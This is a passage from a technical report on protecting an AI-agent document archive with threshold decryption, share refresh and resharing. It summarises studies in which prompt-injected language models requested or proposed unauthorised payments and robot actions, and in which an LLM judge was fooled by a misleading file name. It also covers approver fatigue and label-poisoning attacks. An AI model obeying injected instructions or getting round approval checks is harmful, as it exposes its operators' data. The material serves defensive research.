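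Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of approvers who could together produce a valid approval for a false claim. The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two under a two-of-three rule. It limits which approvals an attacker can produce, but not what a model will request. Under the two-of-three rule with no compromised approvers, Nemotron requested the action in 40% of cases where the claim was false, although no valid approval could exist for those claims.

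Once enough approvers are compromised, the tool offers no protection. In the 960-call experiment, every false claim succeeded when enough approvers were compromised, and none did otherwise. The experiment used only Llama, because Claude and Nemotron had failed behavioural checks in the pilot. The checks also excluded cautious models, so the result is better evidence of how the tool works than of how models behave in general.

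When a message came with an authenticated delegation of authority, Claude and Nemotron requested the action on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts, so the models relied on the message more without getting better at judging whether it was true. In a later test, a verified sender identity made no difference to Claude, which never acted, or to Llama, which acted on 98.3% of false claims with or without it, but it reduced Nemotron's rate from 50% to zero. A message's route had no large effect if the text stayed the same, but results varied by model when agents along the way could rewrite it.

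The two-of-three rule may also have made the system less useful. Under it, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. Even with two approvers compromised, it acted on only 3.3% of false claims, but this looks more like a general reluctance to act than good judgement. Llama completed every legitimate task in the 960-call experiment, so the loss of usefulness depends on the model and the set-up.

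This study tested authorisation, not decryption. Its most useful lesson for the archive is that a fixed check can stop an improper request even if the model tries to make it. But the payment tool checks the approvals after the approvers have signed, and threshold decryption has no such final step. Once three holders have sent an attacker their partial decryptions, no later check can stop the attacker from combining them. The study also assumes that honest approvers don't sign unsupported claims, and its software supplied the signatures, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could persuade a language model to sign or decrypt.

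### What the theorems on threshold approval cover

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proves a threshold theorem for robots controlled by language models. If a high-risk action requires a *t*-of-*n* threshold signature, an attacker who has compromised fewer than *t* signers has a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised action approved. Each signature covers one specific action, with an expiry time and a counter, so the attacker cannot reuse an old approval.

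The theorem follows from the security of the signature scheme and doesn't depend on how the language model behaves. It gives no estimate of how likely an attacker is to compromise *t* signers, and a signer deceived into approving a harmful action is, in effect, compromised.

Chepuri and Srivastava also tested their system, in which an operator signs a description of the robot's task and a program checks every action against it. In 240 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, injected instructions led the models to propose 109 unauthorised actions, and the program rejected all of them. The count of 109 measures the models' behaviour, but the perfect rejection rate mostly confirms that the program applied its rules. These trials didn't involve threshold approval, which the researchers tested with just one hand-made attack.

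A fixed check can enforce only the restrictions written into its rules. In one early failure, the program let a robot return to its base because the rules didn't say that this was allowed only when its battery was low. After the researchers added the condition, the program rejected the same action.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proves a similar result for the signed decisions that let a halted agent resume. An attacker with fewer than the required number of keys cannot produce a valid decision. In tests with 7,000 events across seven scenarios, the software accepted decisions with enough signatures and rejected those that had too few signatures, a forged signature, or two signatures from the same person.

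No language model made any of these decisions. The results show that the software counts and verifies signatures correctly, which the signature scheme and the program's rules already guarantee if there are no bugs. Fernandez explicitly excludes compromised signers from the threat model. If a signer approves something malicious, the system will accept the signature and record who gave it.

### Where to keep the share

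The company could put each share in the model's context, in a tool the model can call, or in a separate service that checks every request against fixed rules.

| Where the share is | What an attacker gets by manipulating the agent |
|---|---|
| In the model's context | The share itself, which works until the company replaces it |
| In a tool the model can call | A partial decryption of any valid ciphertext the attacker chooses |
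| In a separate service with fixed rules | Only the partial decryptions that the rules allow |

Putting the key share in the model's context has no real advantage, because a program has to do the arithmetic anyway. It also exposes the share to the model's provider and to any router that forwards the text. Keeping the share in a file the agent can read is not much better. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites a case from early 2026 in which OpenClaw, an agent framework, lost private keys within five minutes because of a malicious email.

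Specialised hardware can use a key without revealing it, but an attacker can still misuse the key through the agent. Sambrook and Sovio tested this with signing keys and three models that tended to follow injected instructions. With the key in hardware and no other checks, attacks that swapped the document got the wrong one signed in 22.2% of trials. The hardware could not distinguish the operator's request from the attacker's.

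They then added a check that the agent could not change. Before the agent reads any outside text, the operator registers a hash of the document to sign, and the system rejects any other document. Across all the attacks in this test, including attempts to steal the key, the success rate fell from 18.1% to 0% (0 of 144). In a separate test, the protected system completed all ten runs in which a model attempted a legitimate task.

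Their system also uses a language model to judge whether a request matches the user's intention. This model was easier to fool. It approved the request in all 60 trials when the attacker called the substitute file "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio therefore don't rely on the model for their guarantee. If the operator can't name the document in advance, a person has to approve the request.

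The same approach should work for decryption. A staff member could register the ciphertext that an agent needs before the agent starts its task, and each share service could refuse to decrypt anything else. The service must also be the only way to use the share. Sambrook and Sovio warn that an agent that can reach the same key through another program can bypass every check.

### A sample policy for the archive

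Suppose the company keeps its five shares in five separate services, none of which uses a language model. Each service handles a request as follows:

1. Verify the requesting agent's signature and reject the request if it has expired or is a repeat.
2. Check that the ciphertext is valid and read its label.
3. Apply the rule for that label from the table below.
4. Encrypt the partial decryption to the public key that the company has registered for the agent, and never to a key supplied in the request.
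5. Refuse anything that doesn't match a rule, and record the refusal.

| Label | Who may request it | What the service also requires | Weekly limit per agent at each service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Any agent | Nothing | 36 |
| Confidential | Finance and legal agents | A staff member's signature on a task that names the document | 12 |
| Acquisition | Legal agent | Signatures from the company's lawyer and one other named executive | One per approval |

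The limit of 36 requests per service is enough for a finance agent that opens 50 documents a week, because each document needs answers from only three of the five services. If the agent spreads its requests evenly, each service receives 30. Together, the services can give at most 5 × 36 = 180 answers a week, enough for 60 documents. If each service allowed 60 requests, an attacker could rotate among them and open 100 documents a week.

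With this policy, an attacker who controls the finance agent for four weeks can open at most 240 routine documents, or 2.4% of the archive, however persuasive their messages are. To open the draft agreement, they would need the legal agent to make the request and two people to approve it. The policy doesn't stop a manipulated agent from opening a document it is allowed to read and emailing it to the attacker.

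The policy depends on correct labels. If a manipulated research agent marks an acquisition document as routine, preventing later changes to the label does not help. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) examines a similar problem with signed task descriptions. When attackers targeted the step before signing, every resulting violation came from a description they had corrupted before it was signed. A stricter check stopped these attacks but refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. More simply, the company could label every document confidential by default and let only staff change the label to routine.

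All five services also follow the same policy, so a mistake in it affects all of them. The company should have someone other than the policy's author review it, and test it with requests it should refuse.

### Human approvers

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard way for several people to approve an agent's action. It is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted. Each approver signs the exact action on their own device. The system then checks that the approvers are different people with different keys, have the right roles, and all signed within a set period, 15 minutes by default. If any check fails, the action doesn't go ahead.

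This could provide the two signatures for acquisition documents. Each share service should verify the signatures itself. If one gateway checked them for all the services, an attacker who controlled it could approve any request.

Schrock acknowledges that the scheme doesn't prevent approvers from colluding or someone from coercing them all, and that a person registered under several identities can count as more than one approver. A malicious coordinator can also describe the request differently to each approver. Schrock suggests showing later approvers what earlier ones decided, which would make this harder.

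Fatigue may be a more common problem. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to confirm too many actions stop reading and click "agree" out of habit. Schrock adds that more approvers can make this worse, because nobody feels responsible for the decision. If the company's five agents each opened 50 documents a week and every document needed two approvals, staff would face 500 requests, which would take almost 17 hours at two minutes each. If only ten acquisition documents a week needed approval, staff would spend 40 minutes on them.

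Schrock therefore limits group approval to rare actions with serious consequences, and recommends tracking how long approvers take and how often they refuse. An approval that comes seconds after the approver opens the request is evidence of rubber-stamping. Tracking helps identify careless approvers later, but it can't make a decrypted document secret again.

Approvers also need reliable information. A manipulated legal agent could say that it needs the draft agreement for an insurance renewal, and its reply might show no sign of the attack, as happened with thousands of attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The approval screen should therefore show the document's label from the ciphertext and the recipient's registered name from the company's own records, and keep the agent's explanation clearly separate.

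The draft also warns against treating threshold cryptography as a form of human approval. Combining enough shares proves only that enough shares were available, not that anyone reviewed the action. If the company wants two people to review each request for the draft agreement, it has to collect their signatures in a separate step, even though decryption already takes three holders.

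## Refreshing shares and removing a compromised agent

Rules about decryption requests don't stop an attacker who copies the shares, and the attacker doesn't have to copy them all at once. Suppose someone breaks into the orchestrator's machine in January and copies its share, then loses access when the company reinstalls the machine. The attacker gets the research agent's share in June and the finance agent's the following March. They never control more than one agent at a time, but they now have three shares, which is enough to compute the archive key.

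*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced this kind of attacker, which can hold only a limited fraction of the machines at any moment but can move between them and may eventually have held every one. Earlier proofs had assumed that the attacker corrupts a limited set of machines over the whole life of the system. The machines defend against the moving attacker by repeatedly replacing the pieces of secret data they hold, so that a piece stolen today can't be combined with one stolen later. Ostrovsky and Yung prove that this works against some constant fraction of infected machines, but they don't say how large that fraction is.

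### Adding shares of zero

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung, 1995) turns this idea into a protocol for Shamir's scheme. At the start of each period, such as a week or a month, the holders replace all the shares without changing the key.

To do this, they share the number zero. Each agent picks a random polynomial whose constant term is 0 and sends every other agent its value at that agent's number. The orchestrator might pick 3*x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup>, in which case it sends the finance agent, agent 3, the number 54, or 10 modulo 11. Each agent adds up the five numbers it has, including one from itself, and adds the total to its old share. Suppose the five polynomials add up to 2*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>:

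| Agent | Old share | Share of zero | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, orchestrator | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, research | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, finance | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 4, legal | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 5, coding | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The shares now lie on the polynomial 7 + 3*x* + 3*x*<sup>2</sup>, whose constant term is still the key. With the coefficients 3, 8 and 1 from before, the new shares of agents 1, 2 and 3 give 3 × 2 + 8 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. The public key is still 13, so every document in the archive remains readable and writers don't have to change anything.

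If an attacker steals the shares of agents 1 and 2 (9 and 2) before the refresh and agent 3's share (10) after it, combining them gives 3 × 9 + 8 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 53, which is 9 modulo 11, the wrong key. Herzberg and colleagues prove that an attacker who gets at most *t* − 1 shares in each period learns nothing about the secret from them, even if the shares come from different agents each time.

A compromised agent could try to sabotage the refresh by using a polynomial with a constant term of 1. The key would become 8, and nobody could open the archive. The agents check each other's numbers much as they did when they created the key. The orchestrator publishes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 and 2<sup>5</sup>, which equals 9 modulo 23. The finance agent computes 2<sup>10</sup> from the number it received and 8<sup>3</sup> × 9<sup>9</sup> from the published values, and both equal 12 modulo 23. The formula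 does not include a constant term, so a polynomial with one fails the check. The honest agents leave out the cheater's polynomial and alert whoever manages the system.

### What a refresh depends on

The key stays secret only if the attacker compromises fewer than *t* agents in each period. An agent compromised during a refresh counts towards both periods, because the attacker sees its old and new shares. If an attacker controlled the orchestrator and the research agent in March and breaks into the finance agent while it is refreshing on 1 April, they have three March shares, which are enough to recover the key.

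The honest agents must also erase their old shares. Otherwise an attacker who stole two shares in March could break into a third agent in June and find its March share still on the disk. Ostrovsky and Yung stress that no protection against a moving attacker is possible without erasure. An ordinary backup server with March copies of three agents' disks also holds enough shares to compute the key, so the company should back up only the current shares and store them separately.

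The machines must be clean when the refresh begins. If the attacker's program is still running on the finance agent's machine, it reads the new share. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that a machine restarts from read-only memory after an infection and gets fresh random numbers. If an attacker copied the state of a machine's random number generator and the machine continued from that state, the attacker could predict its next polynomial.

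Cleaning a machine has to include replacing the private key it uses for communication, because an attacker with the old key could read the numbers that other agents send it during the refresh. Herzberg and colleagues have each agent create a new key pair every period and sign the new public key with the old private key. An attacker with the old private key could also sign a public key of their own, but the group would then see two different public keys signed with the same private key, which proves that something is wrong.

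The original protocol also requires a common clock and messages that arrive on time. If each of the five agents is offline 5% of the time, almost a quarter of refreshes will miss at least one of them. An agent that misses a refresh is left with an outdated share, but any *t* of the others can help it compute the right one without revealing theirs. This recovery would not have worked in the IACR's election, where the threshold was three of three and only two trustees still had their parts. An attacker may also delay messages on purpose. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh protocol that doesn't need a common clock and so withstands some of these attacks.

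How much a refresh helps depends on how the attacker gets the shares. The table covers five years and again assumes that each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, and that a component common to all five has a 2% chance. It also assumes that the company cleans every machine at each refresh.

| Refresh | Chance of losing the key if agents fail independently | Chance with the shared component included |
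|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Once a year | 0.6% | 10.1% |
| Once a month | 0.005% | 9.6% |

Monthly refreshing almost eliminates the risk from an attacker who collects shares one at a time. Nearly all of the remaining 9.6% risk comes from the shared component.

### Refreshing, resharing and changing the key

A refresh keeps the same holders, the same threshold and the same key. To remove an agent, add one or change the threshold, the company has to reshare the key, giving a new group a new set of shares. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, give an example where a refresh isn't enough. An enemy has permanently taken over two holders and is close to taking over two more. The group can leave the two captured holders out of the next refresh, but it may also want to raise the threshold before the enemy captures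 any more.

Desmedt and Jajodia's method gives a new group of holders shares of the key without rebuilding it. Any *t* of the old holders each treat their own share as a secret and split it among the new group. Each new holder multiplies the pieces it receives by the usual interpolation coefficients and adds them up to get its new share. In *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, Wong, Wang and Wing reject the alternative of rebuilding the key on one machine and splitting it again, because an attacker who controls that machine would see every secret.

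Suppose the company replaces the finance agent with a new machine, number 6, and keeps the threshold at three. The orchestrator, the research agent and the legal agent have the refreshed shares 2, 3 and 1, and their coefficients are 10, 9 and 4. They split their shares with these polynomials:

- Orchestrator: 2 + *x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>
- Research agent: 3 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>
- Legal agent: 1 + 4*x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup>

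Machine 6 receives the values at *x* = 6, which are 3, 1 and 7. It computes 10 × 3 + 9 × 1 + 4 × 7 = 67, which is 1 modulo 11, so its share is 1. In the same way, agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 get 3, 9, 7 and 10. Any three of the five new shares give 7, but combining the old finance agent's share, 10, with any two of them does not.

Wong and colleagues found a flaw in this method. A compromised old holder can split a random number instead of its real share, and the pieces will look consistent to the new holders even though the resulting shares are useless. They solve this by checking the old shares against a public value derived from the secret. In the archive, the public key, 13, can be that value. The three old holders publish 2 raised to the power of their shares, which gives 4, 8 and 2, and the new holders confirm that 4<sup>10</sup> × 8<sup>9</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup> equals 13 modulo 23.

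If the company removed the finance agent without replacing it, four holders would remain. Wong and colleagues' threshold rule would then give two-of-four, so an attacker would need only two shares. Their design also assumes that the servers are diverse enough to have no security flaw in common. Resharing doesn't meet this condition if the agents all run the same framework.

Neither a refresh nor resharing helps once an attacker knows the key, because the key stays the same. The company then has to create a new one and encrypt the documents again. What it needs to do depends on what the attacker took:

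| What the attacker has | What the company should do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One or two shares from the same period | Refresh if the agents are staying, reshare if one has to leave | Whatever the compromised agents had read |
| Three or more shares from the same period | Change the key and encrypt the archive again | Every document whose old ciphertext the attacker has copied |
| The text of a document, but no shares | Stop the leak and replace any passwords in the text | The text itself |

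None of these measures recovers what an attacker has already read. A copy of the draft agreement on the attacker's own computer is unencrypted, so changing the company's keys does not affect it.

### Removing the finance agent after a poisoned update

Suppose the finance agent keeps its share on its own machine and installed the malicious agent-framework version 1.26.1 in November 2026. The other four agents did not update.

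The company should first disconnect the machine from the network and have the other holders stop answering the finance agent's requests. Four holders remain, so staff can still open documents. Investigators may want a copy of the disk, but the copy will contain a share and need as much protection as the original.

Next, the company revokes the agent's identity and every password and key the machine could reach. In the architecture that Budzyn and colleagues propose, a revoked agent can't renew its short-lived certificate, but the current one works until it expires. To lock the agent out immediately, the other agents have to check its status in the registry whenever it tries to connect.

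The company has to revoke everything at once, as an attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner, shows. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged access token from the project. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail* (2026) explains that the team did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials as the team created them. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the team contained this attack in about three hours, but that the attacker returned on 22 March and published two more. A share refresh can fail in the same way if the attacker still has access to a machine when the new shares arrive.

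The company then rebuilds the machine from a version it trusts. Read gives 1.26.0 as the last safe version of agent-framework. Wiping the disk is safer than deleting the malicious files, because a search for the file names used in version 1.26.1 would miss the different ones used in 1.26.2. A version number alone is not enough to identify safe software. The Trivy attacker pointed 76 of one component's 77 version labels to malicious code, so users who asked for their usual version got the malicious one. According to Aqua Security, GitHub even showed an "Immutable" badge next to the changed labels. The company should choose the software by its cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters the code.

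Once the new machine is ready, the other agents reshare the key, giving the new machine a share as machine 6, and erase their old shares. The attacker has one old share and needs two more, so the archive is safe from this theft once at least three of the four other agents have erased theirs.

Finally, the company re-encrypts with new keys any document that the finance agent opened while it was compromised. The attacker may have kept the old keys, which would otherwise also decrypt later versions of those documents. The other documents can stay as they are.

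### When the update reaches the refresh software

The procedure above relies on the other four agents running honest software during the resharing. If the poisoned package is part of the program that refreshes the shares, it runs on every holder while each one has both its old and new shares. The attacker gets all five shares, and the company has to treat the key as stolen.

A subtler attack is to make the random numbers predictable. Suppose an attacker stole the old shares 9 and 2 and can predict that the polynomials will add up to 2*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>. The refresh would pass every check and appear to have worked, but the attacker could add 4 and 1 to the old shares to get the new ones, 2 and 3, without breaking into either machine again. If they later stole the finance agent's new share, 10, they could compute the key.

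One agent with good random numbers is enough to prevent this, as long as the attacker doesn't see the numbers it sends. The company could therefore run separately written refresh software on at least one or two holders. It should also avoid updating this software just before a refresh, since a poisoned version might not have been discovered yet.

If the key has been stolen, the company should first cut off the attacker's access to the archive server, because re-encrypting a document protects it only if the attacker hasn't already copied it. It should then create a new key on clean machines, with software that doesn't contain the poisoned package. Each document also needs a new document key, because an attacker who had extracted the old document keys could still use them if the company only re-encrypted those keys to the new public key.

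Moving 10,000 documents takes 30,000 partial decryptions. Under the sample policy for the share services, one agent can open at most 60 routine documents a week, so the move would take more than three years. The company would need people to approve a temporary exception to the limit for a single closely guarded machine. The whole archive would pass through that machine in readable form.

### When nobody notices the theft

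A scheduled refresh works even if nobody detects the attack. If an attacker copied two shares in January and left, the February refresh makes both useless. But if malicious code stays on the machines, it steals the new shares too, so the company should also rebuild the machines on a schedule, whether or not they seem infected. Ostrovsky and Yung's result holds only if the company cleans machines at least as fast as the attacker infects them.

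If an attacker got three shares in the same month without being noticed, later refreshes don't help because the attacker already has the key. The only protection is to change the key regularly even when nothing seems wrong, for example every quarter, and to keep the shares of old keys elsewhere.

### How often to change the key

Few studies calculate how often a network of agents should change its key. *A Re-Keying Game for Encrypted Multi-Agent Control under Persistent Threats* (Damera and Baras, 2026) does so for 196 simulated vehicles that escort a convoy in formation. The vehicles follow control equations and don't use language models. They send their encrypted positions to a coordinator, which computes on the ciphertexts without decrypting them and returns encrypted results.

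The vehicles use CKKS, an approximate encryption method. Each decrypted result contains a small error that depends on the secret key, and an attacker who sees enough results can work out the key. To hide the error, the vehicles add random noise to each result they act on. More noise keeps a key safe for longer but makes the formation less accurate. The number of control cycles for which a key is safe grows with the square of the noise, so halving the noise cuts that number to a quarter.

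With a tolerance of 5 cm, a key lasts 56 minutes if the vehicles coordinate as a grid whose edges wrap around, and 14 minutes if they coordinate as a ring. Across the five arrangements in the study, the longest key life is 18 times the shortest. Key life also depends on the size of the group, and a fleet of 49 vehicles on the same route would use less than one key a day. The security guarantee ends when a key reaches its limit, but an attacker doesn't necessarily find the key at that moment.

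The study also covers an attacker who falsifies the vehicles' position readings, which can set off an alarm. On the grid, the fleet uses 27 to 30 keys a day if it changes keys an extra time only at the first alarm, and 49 if it does so at every alarm.

These times don't apply to the archive, because ElGamal decryption is exact and doesn't leak the key in this way. The company therefore has no comparable reason to change its key every hour. The leak would matter if the company used CKKS to search encrypted text. Refreshing the shares wouldn't stop it, because each result leaks information about the key itself, and a refresh doesn't change the key.

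In Damera and Baras's study, all 196 vehicles share one key at a time and carry the same list of future keys from the start. An attacker who captured a single vehicle could therefore read the whole fleet's traffic for the rest of the mission, no matter how often the key changed. Damera and Baras leave corrupted agents to future work and suggest that handling them would require distributing the key itself among the agents.

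## Threshold encryption compared with the alternatives

To use threshold encryption, the company has to run five share services, refresh the shares, and reshare the key whenever an agent leaves. Before committing to that work, it should check how much protection it could get from simpler methods, some of which it will need anyway.

The table compares threshold encryption with the alternatives when an attacker controls an agent's machine. In the row on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, the agents belong to three sites that must all take part in every decryption.

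| Method | What one compromised agent reveals | What three reveal | What fails if agents are offline | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each pair | 4 of 10 conversations and every document encrypted to that agent | 9 of 10 conversations and every document encrypted to any of the three | Only the absent agent's own work | Each agent with everything it can read |
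| MLS group | All group messages while the agent is a member | The same messages | Nothing at once, but an absent agent doesn't renew its keys | Every member, and the service that confirms their identities |
| Secure hardware | Little, unless the attacker also controls the protected program | The same for each agent, or everything if the chips have a common flaw | Only the absent agent's own work | The chip maker and the approved program |
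| Short-lived credentials from one key service | Documents the agent may currently request | Documents any of the three may currently request | Nothing, unless the key service is offline too | The key service, which can open the whole archive |
| Homomorphic encryption, three-of-three | The site's own data and the results it receives | Every site's data | All decryption, if even one site is missing | Every site to follow the protocol |
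| Threshold encryption, three-of-five | Documents the agent has received or can get the others to open | The whole archive, if the attacker has the ciphertext | All decryption, once three are offline | The rules on requests, and that no component is common to three holders |

### One key service or five

The closest alternative to threshold encryption is a single key service. It holds the complete archive key and gives each agent a credential limited to its current task, such as one that opens three named invoices for ten minutes. An attacker who steals that credential can open those three invoices until it expires.

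This service could also enforce the sample policy for the archive. An attacker who controlled the finance agent for four weeks would get at most 240 routine documents, the same as with five services. Each document would take one request instead of three, and the company would have no shares to refresh.

Splitting the key helps when an attacker takes over the key service. The earlier illustrative risks were 5% a year for each machine and 2% for a component they share. At those rates, a single service has a 6.9% chance of losing the archive key each year, compared with 2.1% for a three-of-five split. A company that could keep the total risk to its single service below 2.1% would do at least as well without splitting the key, which may be realistic for a small program on a closely guarded machine.

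Splitting the key is easier to justify when the agents belong to several companies, because no company has to let another hold the complete key. It also prevents a single administrator from opening the archive, unless they have access to three holders.

### Group messaging with changing keys

MLS, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9420 in 2023, limits how long a stolen key remains useful. It places members at the leaves of a binary tree, and only the members below a branching point know its key. To renew its keys, a member replaces each key on the path from its leaf to the top and encrypts the replacement for the members on the other side of that branch. In a full tree of 1,024 members, this takes ten encryptions instead of one for each of the other 1,023 members. Every renewal produces a new group key, and members delete the old one.

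If an attacker copies the finance agent's MLS keys and then loses access to the machine, the attacker can't read messages sent after the agent next renews its keys, or earlier messages whose keys the agent had already deleted. But if the attacker's program is still running on the machine, it gets each new key when the agent does.

The company could use MLS for live messages and a threshold for the archive, whose keys have to keep working for years.

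### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that neither the rest of the machine, including the operating system, nor the cloud provider's staff can read. The chip can also sign a hash of the program it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. A key service can then refuse to give a key to any program that doesn't have the expected hash.

Unlike threshold encryption, enclaves can protect a document while an agent is reading it. They also make it harder to secretly replace an approved program. But if the company approves an update that contains a poisoned package, the chip will correctly attest the poisoned program, and the service will give it the key.

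A flaw in the chip can affect every agent that uses it. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract the key that Intel's SGX enclaves use to prove they are genuine. If the company runs its share services in enclaves, it should therefore use chips from three manufacturers and run no more than two services on any one type of chip.

### AgentCrypt

*AgentCrypt*, by researchers at J.P. Morgan (first posted December 2025, last revised May 2026), builds encryption into exchanges between language-model agents without splitting a key. Its security model assumes that an attacker controls everything the language model writes. A fixed program around the language model, called the wrapper, therefore does the encryption, and the language model can't switch it off.

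The design has three levels. At level 1, agents exchange readable text. At level 2, an agent fetches data through a tool that encrypts each item before the agent receives it. At level 3, the agent can read the data and calculate with it, and the wrapper encrypts the answer on its way out.

Levels 2 and 3 use identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as a role name, can serve as a public key. A key centre holds a master key and issues the matching private keys. In one example, an HR agent wants to give Alice, a manager, the salary of an employee named Aron, but confuses him with Aaron. The database agent fetches Aaron's record, which the tool has encrypted for Aaron's manager, so Alice gets the wrong record but can't read it.

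Level 3 must also handle answers that reveal information indirectly. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's if he doesn't. Which salary she receives can reveal whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. The wrapper therefore encrypts the answer so that only someone with permission to see all three salaries can read it. Approved tools can relax this rule for results such as averages.

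Encryption is most useful when agents pass data along a chain. In the loan example, a lending agent requests a customer's credit score from a database agent, and three other agents relay the messages. If the agents encrypted only the connections between them, all three relays would see the score. With *AgentCrypt*, the relays carry ciphertext that only the lending agent can decrypt. A threshold would add nothing here, because the message has one known recipient.

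The benchmark consists of synthetic databases and questions that GPT-4o generated and people checked. The reported results cover 914 scenarios, with 84% of tasks done correctly and privacy preserved in all scenarios. But this total counts the same 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each kind of error, and adds 338 attack or failure scenarios. Counting each scenario once leaves 482, with 70% to 73% of tasks done correctly, depending on how often the four kinds of error occurred together.

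The agents did much worse on the 338 harder scenarios, averaging 63%. They sent data to the right recipient in only 48% of tests with a four-step chain. They failed all 12 scenarios modelled on real attacks, such as a hidden instruction in an email that makes an assistant put private data in a web address, but the attacker would have received only ciphertext.

The perfect privacy score applies only to data with correct labels. The system cannot detect a wrong label, so anyone could read a confidential salary marked as public. In a separate test, researchers removed the labels from some items, and the system stopped on all 120 requests for them without returning data.

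An attacker who took over the key centre could create a private key for every role. The company could reduce this risk by splitting the master key among several holders, which would combine identity-based encryption with a threshold.

### Computing on encrypted data

In the chosen-ciphertext attack on ElGamal, the attacker doubled a hidden message without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption deliberately uses this kind of property. Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, which are enough for most calculations. In the threshold version, one party can compute on everybody's encrypted data, but several have to cooperate to read the result.

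*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) used this to fit a survival model to data on 235 lymphoma patients, divided among three simulated sites. The model estimates how five measurements of gene activity affect the risk of death. The fitting program proposes a set of coefficients. Each site calculates a single number for how well they fit its own patients, encrypts it, and sends it to an aggregator, which adds the three ciphertexts. The sites then jointly decrypt the total, and the program uses it to choose the next coefficients.

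With the key split, the final coefficients differed from those of the same calculation without encryption by at most 1.73 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. When the aggregator held the complete key, they were accurate to 4.76 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Both errors are negligible for a coefficient of about 0.3, so splitting the key did not reduce useful accuracy.

Every site must take part in every decryption, so one missing site halts the fit. If each site were offline 5% of the time, about 14% of rounds would fail. Narasimhan warns against replacing a missing site's answer with an encrypted zero, because the program would fit the wrong model without reporting an error. Losing a share permanently is less serious here than for an archive, since the sites still have their original data and can start again with new keys.

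The experiment ran all three sites inside one program on one machine, so it tested the mathematics but not network delays or whether an attacker who broke into one site could reach another. It also assumed that the sites followed the protocol. A site could send a false number or a faulty partial decryption, and this might go unnoticed.

*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* applies threshold homomorphic encryption to a market for documents. An agent wants to know whether a document is useful before paying for it, but the seller doesn't want to show it before being paid. The protocol works as follows:

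1. The agent and the seller create a two-of-two key, and the seller encrypts the document with it.
2. The agent computes a relevance score and a hash of the document without decrypting either.
3. The agent sends its partial decryptions of both results to the seller, who finishes decrypting them and checks that they don't give away the document.
4. If the seller is satisfied, it sends its own partial decryptions, and the agent learns the score and the hash.
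5. If the agent decides to buy, the seller encrypts the document with a new symmetric key and proves that this key opens a document with the same hash.
6. A program on a blockchain releases the payment when the seller publishes the key.

An attacker who compromises the buying agent can't read documents the agent hasn't paid for, although repeated scores could reveal some of their content. The security analysis assumes the parties don't collude. The last step makes the key public, so anyone who copied the encrypted document on its way to the agent could then read it too, unless the connection had its own encryption.

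Computing the hash under encryption was the slowest step. For an input of 32 bytes, roughly the length of a short phrase, it took 87 seconds, while each partial decryption took about 0.1 seconds and combining the results took 0.01. The hashing time grew roughly in proportion to the input's length, so a page of 3,000 bytes would probably take more than two hours. The relevance score took 0.04 seconds, but it was a simple product of two lists of numbers, much cruder than the judgement of a language model.

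Other calculations on encrypted data are slow too. In *AgentCrypt*'s optional homomorphic mode, sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a cloud machine with four virtual processors. Running a large language model entirely on encrypted text would need vastly more computation, so for now homomorphic encryption suits sums and simple scores better than reading contracts.

If the agents need only a sum, masking takes fewer resources than threshold encryption. In *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation*, each pair of simulated gas plants agrees on a random number. One plant adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when a coordinator adds up the results. There is no decryption key to steal, and the individual figures stay hidden as long as at least two plants are honest. In this simple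 form, though, a plant that drops out partway leaves random numbers that don't cancel.

### What threshold decryption costs

Ordinary threshold decryption of an archive document requires much less computation and communication. A recipient without a share sends three requests and receives three replies. It can send the requests simultaneously, so the exchange takes one round trip however many holders there are. Each share service performs a few operations, each taking well under a millisecond on a modern server. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, an agent that opens 50 documents a week would spend about five seconds a week waiting for the holders.

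The delay from threshold decryption should be hard to notice, because a language model usually takes seconds to write a reply and may take minutes to finish a longer task. This is an inference from the number of steps, since measurements of threshold decryption inside working language-model agents are scarce. A slow or overloaded holder would add more delay than the arithmetic, and asking a person for approval would take far longer than either.

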